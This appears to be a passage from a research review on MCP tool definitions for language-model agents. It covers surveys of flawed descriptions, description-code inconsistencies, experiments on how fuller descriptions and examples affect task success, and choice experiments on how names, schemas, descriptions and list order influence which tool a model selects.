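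The figure for examples is the hardest to interpret. Under the models' instructions, a description that is clear without examples gets full marks, and one that consists only of examples gets the lowest mark. A description should therefore not lose marks just for lacking examples, yet 77.9% of the tools failed. The models may have been marking down short descriptions again. They also agreed with one another least on this part, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.76 to 0.90 on the others.

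### Descriptions compared with code

A description can satisfy every part of that rubric and still be false. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for false descriptions as well as incomplete ones. They collected 10,831 MCP servers from GitHub and four other platforms in March 2025 and compared the tools' descriptions with their code in four steps:

1. Software converted each server's source code into a syntax tree and searched it for the patterns that programmers use to register tools. It then paired each tool's description with the code that implements the tool.
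2. GPT-4o mini read each pair and listed any mismatches or omissions.
3. An automated sorting process grouped similar problems together, creating a new category whenever a problem did not fit an existing one.
4. The researchers matched the categories by hand to quality standards from the literature on software documentation.

This produced 18 kinds of smell under four headings.

| Heading | Smells and number of cases |
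|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137), undeclared behaviour (931), non-existent behaviour (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behaviour (72) |
| Functionality | Repeated tool name (7,894), confusing account of what the tool does (3,572), no conditions for use (2,972), confusing conditions for use (1,583) |
| Completeness | No description of return values (3,093), no description of parameters (1,285), missing side effects (773), no parameter type (14) |
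| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904), too many technical terms (467), useless qualifiers (324), repeated account of what the tool does (154) |

The currency converter's definition would have a wrong parameter meaning if it defined `amount` as the sum the customer wants to receive, while the code used it as the sum to convert. A model that followed the definition would get the wrong answer.

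These counts are hard to turn into rates because Wang and colleagues variously call the counted items servers, tools and cases, and do not give the total number of tools. They calculate that repeated names affect 73% of the corpus by dividing 7,894 by all 10,831 servers. But their tally of servers by registration method adds up to only 8,434, so about 2,400 servers apparently yielded no definitions. If the 7,894 cases are servers, repeated names affect about 94% of the servers with usable definitions.

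A repeated name may not be a flaw either, since it causes confusion only if an application connects to both servers. Names repeat more often as a collection grows. Wang and colleagues also do not explain how they counted the repeats, which cannot be found by comparing a tool's description with its own code.

Tools that share a name usually differ in the rest of their text. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 working servers and found that only 0.4% exactly repeated another tool's name and description. Among the rest, no tool closely resembled one on a different server. But the method compares wording, so it would miss tools that do the same job but have different descriptions.

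Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, provide a clearer estimate of how often descriptions are wrong. They checked 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found that 9.93% had a description that did not match the code. Their definition has two parts. Let Φ be what a tool does and Ψ its side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if

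Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊄ Ψ(claimed).

The description must therefore state the tool's function correctly and disclose all its side effects. Overclaiming was particularly common. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool that searches only local files but is described as searching cloud files too. The 9.93% also includes descriptions too vague to establish what the tool does, such as "process local files", as well as false ones.

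A model asked to find inconsistencies tends to find too many, while one asked to confirm consistency tends to miss some. Shi and colleagues therefore asked both questions about each tool and used a further prompt to settle any disagreement. They report that this made the labels noticeably more accurate. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini only to list problems, so some of the 3,449 wrong parameter meanings may be false alarms.

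The two results may still be compatible if Wang and colleagues counted servers. With an error rate of 9.93% per tool and errors spread evenly, a server with nine tools would have about a 61% chance of at least one error. The real share of affected servers must be lower, because Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of servers had most of the problems.

### One task and 78 sets of parameters

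The largest collection of definitions is the set of 367,174 tool records that Li and colleagues used. The data came from Li and Gao (2025), who gathered 67,057 servers from six public registries for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. The tool records cover five of those registries. The same tool can appear in several of them, so 367,174 is not a count of distinct tools.

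Li and colleagues used an AI agent to find tools that do the same job, removed the duplicates and compared the rest. They did not label the whole collection for smells. They compared 288 tools for sending an email, of which 169 were named `send_email` or a variant such as `sendEmail`.

Those 169 tools had 78 different sets of parameters. The most common set, `to`, `subject`, `body`, `cc` and `bcc`, covered 14.8% of them. Another 71 rare sets together covered 53.8%, or about 91 tools, so most of the 71 appeared only once. Some of the differences are trivial, such as using `message` instead of `body`. Others could mislead a model. One tool calls the recipient `to` and another calls it `recipient_id`, which sounds like an account number but can mean an email address.

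Most of the 78 sets may be perfectly usable, but their variety means that a model cannot rely on having seen `send_email` before and has to read the schema each time. The description often gives little help. Of the 169 descriptions, 65.1% were brief and only 18.3% explained both the parameters and the return values. These figures may slightly overstate the quality of descriptions, because Li and colleagues had already removed tools with no description or no listed parameters.

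### Why the surveys give different figures

Hasan and colleagues found that 89.3% of tools lacked adequate guidance on when to use them. Wang and colleagues found 2,972 cases with no conditions for use, equivalent to about 35% of the servers that yielded definitions. The share of tools would be smaller. The two surveys differ more on parameters. Hasan and colleagues found inadequate parameter explanations in 84.3% of tools, while Wang and colleagues found 1,285 cases with no parameter descriptions, equivalent to about 15% of those servers.

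Much of this gap arises because the studies count different things as flaws. The rubric penalises weak guidance, while "no conditions for use" covers only missing guidance. Wang and colleagues count confusing conditions separately (1,583 cases). The rubric also sets the same requirements for every tool, so a simple tool loses marks for lacking a warning about its limits even when it doesn't need one. GPT-4o mini had no such checklist when it compared text with code, and it may not have reported every omission.

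The studies have conflicting standards for a good description. Hasan and colleagues' example of a high-quality description, for a tool called Sequential Thinking, explains nine parameters and gives the model ten instructions. Under their rubric, only descriptions of four or more sentences can get top marks for length. Wang and colleagues treat irrelevant detail as a flaw and found 2,904 cases of it. A developer who lengthened a description to satisfy the rubric could easily add detail that Wang and colleagues would count as irrelevant.

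The surveys also sample different kinds of servers. Servers that researchers choose for benchmarks are probably better maintained than most, because the researchers need them to work. Afsar measured this kind of bias by drawing 400 servers at random from the 7,258 in the official registry that run on the user's own machine. Of these, 48.8% started and responded, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed to start for other reasons. Of 24 servers picked by hand, 66.7% started and responded. Each server got only one attempt, so some that failed might have worked on a second try.

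Afsar found no serious schema errors among the 2,766 tools on the working servers, and all but seven tools had a description. Optional annotations, which indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data or might delete it, were missing much more often. On the randomly drawn servers, 58.8% of tools had none, compared with 41.5% on the hand-picked servers. If descriptions are also worse on randomly drawn servers, the smell rates that Hasan and colleagues found would be even higher in a random sample, but none of these surveys applied the rubric to one.

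Afsar also compared the real tools with those in BFCL. With exact repeats removed, 16.7% of BFCL's tools closely resembled another in name and description, versus 2.8% of the real ones. BFCL's definitions therefore poorly represent the range of definitions on public servers.

The two smell surveys describe MCP as it was in 2025, and the official registry has grown quickly since. Afsar counted 16,548 servers in mid-July 2026 and 24,135 less than six weeks later. Old entries seem to change slowly. According to Afsar, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked 19,099 servers for about 89 days and found rewritten registry descriptions for only 8.6% of them. Those descriptions cover whole servers, however, and nobody has measured how often developers revise the descriptions of individual tools.

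### How reliable the labels are

Models assigned the smell labels in both surveys, and neither paper reports that a person checked them. The human checks that the papers do report covered other parts of the work, so they don't establish how many smell labels were wrong. Two of the rubric's authors independently read the 15 sources on writing descriptions and agreed closely about which parts each source recommended. Wang and colleagues matched their categories to documentation standards by hand and reviewed a sample of the descriptions a model wrote for a later experiment.

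Hasan and colleagues argue that models are suitable judges of tool descriptions because models are the ones that read them. Their three judges mostly agreed, but all three followed the same rubric, so they would tend to agree even where the rubric was wrong. The score a model gives a description also doesn't measure how well that model can use the tool. GPT-4.1 mini might give `create_invoice` a low score and still call it correctly every time.

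A small human check would have been feasible. *Same Name, Different Server* estimated its security scanner's error rate from a hand-labelled sample. Having people label a few hundred tool descriptions in the same way would show how often they agree that a tool's purpose is unclear or a parameter is described incorrectly.

Another problem is that the rubric assumes the advice behind it is right. Only two of the 15 sources mentioned stating a tool's limitations, and only three mentioned length, although Anthropic's documentation recommends both. The advice is mostly practitioners' opinion, and the surveys do not test it. When Hasan and colleagues later rewrote the descriptions in one benchmark to fix all the smells, task success rose by a median of only 5.85 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that descriptions had a large effect on which of several equivalent tools a model chose,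 but being chosen more often does not make a tool work better.

Some smells are much more likely to cause failures than others. Hasan and colleagues describe a Yahoo Finance share-price tool whose description calls for either `period` or "start and end", but never lists the start and end dates as inputs or gives their format. In their illustrative scenario, a user asks about the previous March, and the model requests several years of prices because `period` is the only option it can interpret. Another version of the tool fixes this by listing `start_date` and `end_date` with the format `yyyy-mm-dd`. The 97.1% figure counts both missing date formats, which can lead a model to make a bad call, and descriptions that are one sentence too short, which may do no harm.

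## Experiments on what a definition should say: purpose, guidance, parameters and examples

To find out which flaws matter, researchers have to change a definition while keeping the tool and tasks the same, then see whether the model does better. The few experiments of this kind suggest that fuller descriptions usually help, although the gains vary widely between kinds of task. Researchers have much less evidence about which parts of a description improve results, and they and developers still disagree about the value of example calls.

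### Documentation against demonstrations in 2023

Early work on tools mostly taught models by demonstration. Developers put a few example requests in the prompt, each with the calls that solved it, and hoped the model would generalise. Google Research's *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* tested this with Flan-PaLM, Flan-UL2 and GPT-3 on question-answering benchmarks and found that, in almost all settings, models shown demonstrations of tool use did no better than models without tools.

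Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, tested whether written documentation could replace demonstrations. For their main test, they renamed 200 commands for managing Google's cloud services to create tools that no model had seen in training. For example, `gcloud compute create`, which creates a virtual machine, became `llmvm compute make`. They wrote 50 questions that each required at least two commands. The documentation for all 200 commands was too long for the prompt, so they used a keyword search to select the most relevant pages for each question.

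The table gives results for two OpenAI models. The F1 score combines the share of a model's commands that were right with the share of the needed commands that it wrote. A perfect score is 1.

| Prompt contains | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Demonstrations only (best result) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Documentation only | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.35 on average | 0.42 to 0.44 |

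Demonstrations did badly because a handful of them cannot cover 200 commands and all their options. For example, one question required the option `--port`, but a model that had seen only demonstrations wrote `-P`, which does the same job in a familiar Linux command. When given the documentation, the model used `--port`.

Documentation also helped with smaller sets of tools, though by very different amounts. When the prompt had no demonstrations, adding documentation raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score from 78.25 to 79.91 on science questions with seven tools, and from 84.13 to 92.69 on maths questions about tables with nine tools. On a test of statements about pairs of images, with 20 tools, the score rose from 0 to 63.40. The gains probably differed because the model could guess what a search engine does, but not how to call unfamiliar image tools.

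When Hsieh and colleagues truncated each page of documentation to different lengths, scores rose with length up to about 600 words and then fell. They attribute the fall to the trouble models then had with long documents, so the 600-word limit probably doesn't apply to current models.

These results apply only partly to modern definitions. A model today almost always gets a parameter schema, so the choice is rarely between documentation and nothing. The demonstrations were also whole solved tasks, whereas the examples in a modern definition usually show a single call. The experiment supports writing documentation, but it doesn't show that short example calls are useless.

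### Rewriting every description in a benchmark

In February 2026, Hasan and colleagues tested fuller descriptions on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks that agents carry out with 202 tools on 18 real MCP servers. The tasks cover finance, code repositories, 3D design, maps, browser automation and web search. Software runs an average of 3.3 checks on the results of each task, and a task succeeds only if it passes all of them.

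The researchers produced the new descriptions in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each description to cover the tool's purpose, usage guidance, limitations and parameters more fully.
2. The researchers wrote at least two requests for each tool, one that should work and one that should fail or return nothing. They ran these through Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, and saved the calls and results.
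3. GPT-4.1 mini combined the rewritten text and the saved calls into a description with five parts: purpose, guidance, limitations, parameter explanations and examples.

Because of the second step, the new descriptions could include facts about the tools' behaviour that the originals omitted, so the experiment tested better information as well as better writing. The three models that had looked for smells in the survey also scored the new descriptions. The median score on every part of the rubric rose from 2 or less to nearly 5, the maximum.

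Agents then attempted the tasks with the new descriptions. A step is roughly one round in which the agent queries its model and may then call a tool.

| Model | Success with original descriptions | Success with new descriptions | Average steps with original | Average steps with new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.91% | 25.97% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
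| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.58% | 21.21% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

The median gain for the four models was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. Agents also got further on tasks they didn't complete. The average share of checks passed rose by a median of 15.12%.

For three of the four models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5), however, the researchers took the results for the original descriptions from the earlier MCP-Universe paper. New runs would have been too expensive, at $75 to $600 per model for one pass through the benchmark. They also had to use a different search server for the web tasks, since the original one allowed only 250 free queries a month. The comparisons for these three models may therefore reflect changes in the testing conditions as well as the descriptions.

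Qwen3-Next was the only model that Hasan and colleagues ran with both sets of descriptions under the same conditions. It completed 49 tasks instead of 36, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.02). To save space in its context, they gave this model only the purpose, guidance and limitations. The best-controlled result in the study therefore supports including those three parts, but provides no evidence about parameter explanations or examples.

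The increase in steps is even harder to interpret. The three models with borrowed baselines took 54% to 102% more steps, but Qwen3-Next took 26% fewer. Hasan and colleagues think richer descriptions encourage agents to explore more thoroughly. In one maps task, for example, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of 11 checks instead of 8, although the run still counted as a failure.

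That explanation may be right for some tasks, but the figures for Qwen3-Next are hard to reconcile. According to the paper, about 74% of the model's tasks took more steps with the new descriptions, even though the average fell by 2.5 steps. For both figures to be correct, the other 26% of tasks would need to have shortened by at least 12 steps on average, which is unlikely because the average task originally took fewer than 10. The 67.46% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much fuller descriptions increase the number of steps.

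### The results as numbers of tasks

Some of the percentages in this study come from very few tasks. The table shows how many tasks agents completed with the original and new descriptions, calculated from the published success rates.

| Subject (number of tasks) | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-Coder | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (40) | 16 → 23 | 16 → 29 | 20 → 27 | 20 → 26 |
| Code repositories (33) | 2 → 7 | 1 → 6 | could not run | 6 → 6 |
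| 3D design (19) | 5 → 6 | 5 → 4 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 2 |
| Maps (45) | 4 → 14 | 4 → 7 | 8 → 8 | 5 → 6 |
| Browser automation (39) | 9 → 10 | 10 → 9 | 6 → 6 | 5 → 5 |
| Web search (55) | 6 → 6 | 6 → 5 | 15 → 10 | 0 → 4 |

Of the 24 combinations of model and subject, 13 improved, 4 got worse, 6 stayed the same and 1 could not run. Hasan and colleagues report the four declines as regressions in 16.67% of cases. That figure may overstate the risk, because three of the declines, all with Qwen3-Coder, are a single task each: 1 of 19 design tasks, 1 of 39 browser tasks and 1 of 55 web tasks. Agents' behaviour varies from run to run, so the result of one task could easily change even if the descriptions did not.

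The fourth decline is larger, with GLM-4.5 completing 10 web tasks instead of 15, but this is one of the comparisons affected by the change of search server. The study therefore provides little evidence that fuller descriptions do harm, though it can't rule out harm. Small gains need the same caution, since 3 of the 13 improvements are also differences of a single task.

Most of the improvement came from finance. Across all the models, the new descriptions added a net 57 completed tasks, and 33 of them were in finance, which makes up only 17% of the benchmark. Browser automation had no net change, and web search lost two tasks. The median change across the 23 combinations that ran was 2.57 percentage points. The headline figure of 5.85 is higher because it is the median of the four models' overall gains.

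The counts may be off by a few tasks because the published figures are not entirely consistent. For instance, Qwen3-Coder's original results add up to 42 completed tasks, but its overall success rate implies 46.

### Testing shorter descriptions

Because longer descriptions cost more, Hasan and colleagues also tested whether some parts could be removed. They chose five combinations of model and subject, three in which the full description had helped and two in which it had apparently hurt. They tried removing the examples, and also tried keeping only the purpose and one other part. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

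| Description contains | Finance, GPT-4.1 (of 40) | Maps, GPT-4.1 (of 45) | Repositories, Qwen3-Coder (of 33) | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder (of 19) | Web search, GLM-4.5 (of 55) | Total (of 192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 23 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 57 |
| All except examples | 22 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 52 |
| Purpose and guidance | 27 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 52 |
| Purpose and examples | 25 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 50 |
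| Purpose and limitations | 19 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 49 |
| Purpose and parameter explanations | 16 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 40 |

No version of the description did best in every test. GPT-4.1 completed the most finance tasks with only purpose and guidance, but it did best on map tasks with the full description. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the right combination depends on the model and the subject.

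Chance could account for much of this variation, because each version had only one run on each set of tasks. In 3D design, the best and worst versions are just two tasks apart. The differences in finance and maps are larger and more likely to be real. One possible reason is that some tasks depend on rules about dates, which belong under guidance, while others may depend on limits or on the meaning of a parameter. The quality of the text that GPT-4.1 mini generated also varied, so a tool might have a useful guidance section and a confusing limitations section. The effect of removing a section therefore depends partly on how well it was written.

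Parameter explanations in the description added the least, possibly because the model already had the inputs' names and types from the parameter schema. Nobody removed the explanations from the schema itself, so the result doesn't show that developers can leave parameters unexplained.

The experiment also didn't test the purpose alone, so it doesn't show how much guidance or any other part adds to a bare statement of what the tool does. Examples were the only part removed while everything else stayed, so the table doesn't show what happens when an otherwise complete description loses its guidance.

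Hasan and colleagues also compared the full descriptions with the best shorter version for each set of tasks. Agents completed 46 tasks with either version, another 15 only with the shorter versions, and another 11 only with the full ones. The shorter versions' slight lead is misleading because the researchers picked them after seeing the results. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a shorter version on one set of tasks and testing it on another.

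### How a sentence about dates changes a call

The finance tasks used `get_historical_stock_prices`, the tool whose vague description of its date inputs came up in the survey. This tool is an example of how a small addition to a definition can change what a model sends.

Suppose a user wants Salesforce's share price on 2 December 2020. If the definition doesn't state a date format, the model might write `02/12/2020`, which software using the American format would read as 12 February.

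The model might then give 2 December as both the start and the end date. When the researchers tried a same-day request, the tool returned nothing, because it needs a range longer than zero days. Under the new guidance, the model should therefore set the end date one day later than expected and make sure the dates include trading days. The table applies these rules to some illustrative calls.

| Request | Call without the rule | Rule in the definition | Call with the rule |
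|---|---|---|---|
| Price on 2 December 2020 | `start_date: "02/12/2020"` | Write dates as yyyy-mm-dd | `start_date: "2020-12-02"` |
| Price on 2 December 2020 | Start `2020-12-02`, end `2020-12-02` | Set the end date a day later | Start `2020-12-02`, end `2020-12-03` |
| Latest price as of Saturday 5 December 2020 | Start `2020-12-05`, end `2020-12-06` | Include trading days | Start `2020-12-04`, end `2020-12-05` |

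A parameter schema can specify the date format, but the other two rules have to be in prose. JSON Schema has no standard way to require one date to be later than another, and it has no built-in calendar of stock exchange closures. Violations are also easy to miss, because the call is well formed and the tool returns an empty result instead of an error. The agent may then waste a step retrying or tell the user that no price exists.

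Hasan and colleagues think rules like these explain why GPT-4.1 did so well in finance with only purpose and guidance. They also think the generated limitations interfered. According to one line, a contradiction about prices within a single day "requires disambiguation", but the description didn't include instructions for resolving it. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by deleting that line. The version with purpose and examples also did better than the full description, perhaps because a sample call can show the same date rules.

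Anthropic reports a similar problem with its web search tool in its guide to writing tools. Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to search queries, which skewed the results, and the developers fixed this by improving the tool's description. Anthropic also credits precise changes to tool descriptions for Claude Sonnet 3.5's record score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but gives no before-and-after figures for either change. Still, both cases suggest a practical method of finding a recurring mistake in the agent's calls and adding a sentence to the tool's description that would prevent it.

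### The dispute over examples

Hasan and colleagues removed examples from otherwise complete descriptions and found no statistically significant loss in task success (p > 0.20). They take this as support for Anthropic's advice to concentrate on the description. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, a guide from the time of Claude Opus 4, told developers to add examples only after fully developing the description.

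Anthropic has since become more enthusiastic about examples. In November 2025, its *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a separate field for them and reported that they raised accuracy on "complex parameter handling" from 72% to 90%, which would eliminate almost two-thirds of the errors.

The post illustrates the problem using a tool called `create_ticket`, which files requests for technical support. Its schema requires only a title. Optional inputs include a priority, a due date, details of the person making the request and escalation settings. The schema does not specify how to write the due date, what a user ID looks like, when to include contact details or how the priority relates to the escalation settings.

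Anthropic answers these questions with three sample calls. The first is a ticket for a critical login failure, with every section filled in, including a due date in the form `2024-11-06` and the user number `USR-12345`. The second is a request for a dark colour scheme, with the user's name and number but no contact details. The third is a request to update some documentation and has only a title. From these, a model can infer the formats and how much information each kind of ticket needs.

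The only evidence for the improvement is one sentence about internal testing. The post does not name the model, give the number of test cases, explain what counted as accurate or state whether the definitions without examples had good descriptions. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) announced in February 2026 that the feature was generally available, but gave no further figures on examples.

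*Few-shot prompting to improve tool-calling performance*, from LangChain, which sells software for building agents, also reports large gains from adding examples, particularly on complex tasks. The examples were pairs of inputs and desired outputs placed in the prompt, so they are closer to the demonstrations that Hsieh and colleagues tested than to sample calls inside a definition.

Several differences between the studies might explain why Anthropic found a large effect and Hasan and colleagues did not.

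Anthropic apparently measured whether parameters were right, while Hasan and colleagues measured whether whole tasks succeeded. This difference can't be the full explanation, because errors in individual calls compound. If a task depended on three complex calls, with no chance to correct mistakes, raising the accuracy of each from 72% to 90% would raise task success from 37% to 73%. But the agents in the MCP-Universe experiment could often try again after an error, and many of their tasks probably failed for reasons unrelated to parameters.

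Hasan and colleagues removed examples from descriptions that still had guidance and parameter explanations. If the guidance already states the date format, an example that demonstrates it adds little. Purpose and examples together did about as well as purpose and guidance (50 and 52 tasks), which fits this explanation. Anthropic's `create_ticket` definition, by contrast, has no explanatory text, so its examples add much more information. If the definitions in Anthropic's internal tests were similarly bare, a few sentences of description might have produced much of the same gain.

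**Tool complexity.** Anthropic expects examples to help less with simple tools or familiar formats such as web addresses. MCP-Universe has a broad mix of tools, so examples could help greatly with a few of them without changing the overall result much.

Anthropic advises developers to write one to five realistic examples that show minimal, partial and complete calls. Hasan and colleagues used real calls, but Claude chose the arguments and GPT-4.1 mini put the examples into the description. The examples also included failed calls and the tools' results. They were longer than hand-picked examples and may have been less instructive. For the browser tools, the examples were so long that the researchers had to leave them out.

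Small samples could also explain much of the disagreement. Removing the examples reduced the number of completed tasks from 57 to 52 out of 192, a loss of 2.6 percentage points. Per-task results aren't available for this comparison, but the full descriptions and the best shorter ones led to different outcomes on 26 tasks. If removing the examples changed the outcome on about as many, the 95% interval for its effect would run from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 8. So although the difference wasn't significant, the loss could still be large enough for many developers to care about.

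Anthropic's figure could be just as uncertain. If its test had 50 cases, the improvement would be nine more correct answers, and the usual 95% confidence interval for two separate groups would run from about 3 to 33 percentage points. With several hundred cases, the estimate would be much more precise.

Together, the results support adding examples for tools whose correct use is hard to explain in a schema, but give little reason to add them to every tool. There is even less evidence about examples of outputs. Hasan and colleagues included outputs in their examples but never tested them separately. Anthropic recommends documenting a tool's output format when Claude will write code to process the output, because the code has to refer to the right fields, but it has no measurements for this advice either.

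### Removing the schema and examples together

A medical study from October 2026 has a larger sample, although it tests a somewhat different use of definitions. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a system for 55 medical calculators, such as those that estimate kidney function or the risk of a heart problem. (This is not the team behind ComplexFuncBench.) GPT-5.5 wrote the calculators as programs. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read each patient's notes and extracted the values the calculator needed.

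The small model's prompt included a schema with each input's type, units and allowed values. It also covered conventions that a model could not easily guess, such as using null for a required value missing from the notes and false for an absent risk factor. Three worked examples for the same calculator followed. The researchers chose the examples so that, across all the calculators, they covered all 328 required inputs. The demonstrations in the 2023 cloud experiment failed partly because they lacked such coverage.

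With the schema and examples, the system got 86.73% of 1,100 cases right. Without them, it got 79.18% right, a loss of 7.55 percentage points, or 83 cases, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The system used a version of Qwen3-8B trained for this task. When the ordinary version replaced it and the schema and examples were kept, accuracy was 83.73%, still higher than the trained model's accuracy without them.

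But the researchers removed the schema and the examples at the same time, so the 7.55 points can't be divided between them. Removing the schema might account for nearly all the loss, or keeping the examples might have prevented most of it. The model's training may also have affected the result. The model may have learned some conventions well enough to manage without instructions, which would make the loss smaller than for a model without that training. But if its training prompts always contained a schema and examples, it might have done badly because the new prompts looked unfamiliar.

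The study doesn't test tool selection either, because the system identified the calculator before Qwen3-8B received the notes. It measures only how well the model filled in the inputs, and a complete definition couldn't prevent every mistake. In one case, the schema included high cholesterol as an input, but the notes mentioned only atorvastatin, a drug that treats it, and the model failed to infer that the patient had the condition.

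## Choice experiments between equivalent tools: what sways selection

An agent may have several tools that can do the same job, especially if its developer has connected it to several servers. Public registries list hundreds of tools just for sending email. The model has no direct evidence of which tool works best, so its choice depends largely on how the tools' definitions are worded and the order in which they are listed. Researchers have measured these influences by offering models groups of interchangeable tools. The names and layout of parameters can strongly affect the choice, and models call a tool more often when its description praises it, whether or not the praise is deserved. When the tools don't differ in any other way, most models choose the first one listed.

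### How the experiments work

In a choice experiment, every tool on offer can do the job, whereas a benchmark such as BFCL treats one call as right and the others as wrong. The researcher writes two versions of one field, such as the description, keeps everything else the same and counts how often the model calls each version. If the field made no difference, each of *m* tools would get 1/*m* of the calls. Position in the list also affects the choice, so the researcher repeats each comparison in different orders so that both versions appear equally often in every position. Any remaining difference in selection rate measures the model's preference for one version.

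Suppose the travel company's agent had two currency converters that differed only in one parameter name, `from_currency` or `source`. If the model called the `from_currency` version in 80 of 100 trials, with the tools' order balanced, the name would clearly affect selection. The experiment wouldn't show that the model makes fewer mistakes with `from_currency`, because it doesn't measure mistakes.

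Li and colleagues published the most detailed experiment of this kind in October 2026. For each of five common tasks, they chose a common and a less common form of the parameter schema from real MCP tools.

| Task | Common form | Less common form |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` |
| Get the weather | `location` | `input` |
| Report an issue on GitHub | `owner`, `repo`, `title`, `body` | One object called `params_dict` |
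| Place an order | `customer_id`, `item_id`, `quantity` | The same three inside `create_order_requests` |
| Propose a code change on GitHub | Separate `owner` and `repo` | One `repository` field |

The other fields also had two versions each. For the email task, the tool was named `send_email` or `send_gmail`, the server was named `email-server` or `message-server`, and the description was either one short sentence or a longer text explaining the parameters and the result.

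The five models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, with extended reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Each model received 50 requests per task and chose from lists of two, three or five tools. The three-tool lists produced 1,200 trials per model and task. Li and colleagues recorded the call but never ran the tool.

### From coefficients to probabilities

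To separate the effect of a field from the effect of order, Li and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choices between alternatives. The probability that the language model chooses the tool in position *i* is

Pr(*Y* = *i*) = exp(β*xᵢ* + γ*ᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(β*xⱼ* + γ*ⱼ*)

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the tool has the common form of the field (or the longer description) and 0 if it has the other form. The coefficient β measures how much the first form increases a tool's chance of being selected, and γ*ᵢ* measures the advantage of position *i* over the last position. The denominator sums over all tools in the list.

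Suppose one of three tools has the favoured form and order has no effect, so every γ is 0. With β = 3.82, the favoured tool has a weight of exp(3.82) ≈ 45.6 and the other two have a weight of 1 each. The favoured tool's selection probability is therefore 45.6 / 47.6, or about 96%. With β = 1.48, its weight is 4.39 and its probability is 4.39 / 6.39, or about 69%. With β = 0, its probability would be 33%.

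Tool order can change these results a great deal. If the favoured tool is listed last and γ = 2 for the first position, the first tool has a weight of 7.39. The favoured tool's probability then falls from 96% to 84% with the larger coefficient, and from 69% to 34% with the smaller one, in which case the model would usually pick the first tool.

With three tools, Li and colleagues found median coefficients of 3.82 for parameter schemas and 1.48 for server names. The table adds the other two fields, using medians calculated from their published estimates. The medians use the absolute values of only those estimates whose 95% intervals exclude zero.

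| Field | Estimates that exclude zero | Median size | Probability for one favoured tool in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 3.82 | 96% |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 1.72 | 74% |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 1.48 | 69% |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 0.84 | 54% |

The medians somewhat exaggerate the typical effect, particularly for tool names, because they leave out estimates too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also leave out a few cases with no finite estimate. In two of these, Gemini and Qwen always chose a GitHub tool with separate fields.

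Schema changes had the largest effects, and nearly all of them favoured the common form. All 21 clear effects of descriptions favoured the longer text. Server names had less consistent effects. Gemini, for example, chose `pygithub-server` more often than `github-server`.

When two email tools differed in all four fields at once, the schema still had the largest estimated effect for four of the five models. For Qwen, the description had a slightly larger effect.

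This ranking depends on which edits the researchers chose. Changing `send_email` to `send_gmail` is a small edit, while replacing four named inputs with `params_dict` removes most of the information about what the tool needs. Neither tool's short description listed those inputs, so choosing the tool that named them was arguably sensible. A tool name less informative than `send_gmail` might have had a much larger effect.

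The benefit of a longer description also depended on how many competing tools had one. In the email task, Gemini strongly favoured the longer description when only one of three tools had it (β = 3.50), but favoured the short one when two of three had the longer version (β = −1.83). Gemini may partly have been choosing whichever description stood out. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek also favoured longer descriptions when these were in the minority, but had no clear preference when they were in the majority. A developer who improves a description may therefore lose some of the advantage when competitors do the same.

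### What a parameter name suggests

Li and colleagues then renamed a single parameter of the email tool. The five models chose the renamed tool in 1% to 10% of two-tool trials when `to` was changed to `recipient_id`, and in 35% to 51% when it was changed to `receiver`. Changing `body` to `text` made almost no difference.

`recipient_id` sounds like an account number, but the user has supplied an email address. This mismatch is a more likely explanation for the result than matching words in the request, which can't fully explain it because none of the requests contained "receiver". When Li and colleagues gave the corresponding fields of both tools the same written descriptions, the penalty almost disappeared, and the models chose the tool with `to` in 50% to 60% of trials. A short description in the schema can therefore make up for a misleading name.

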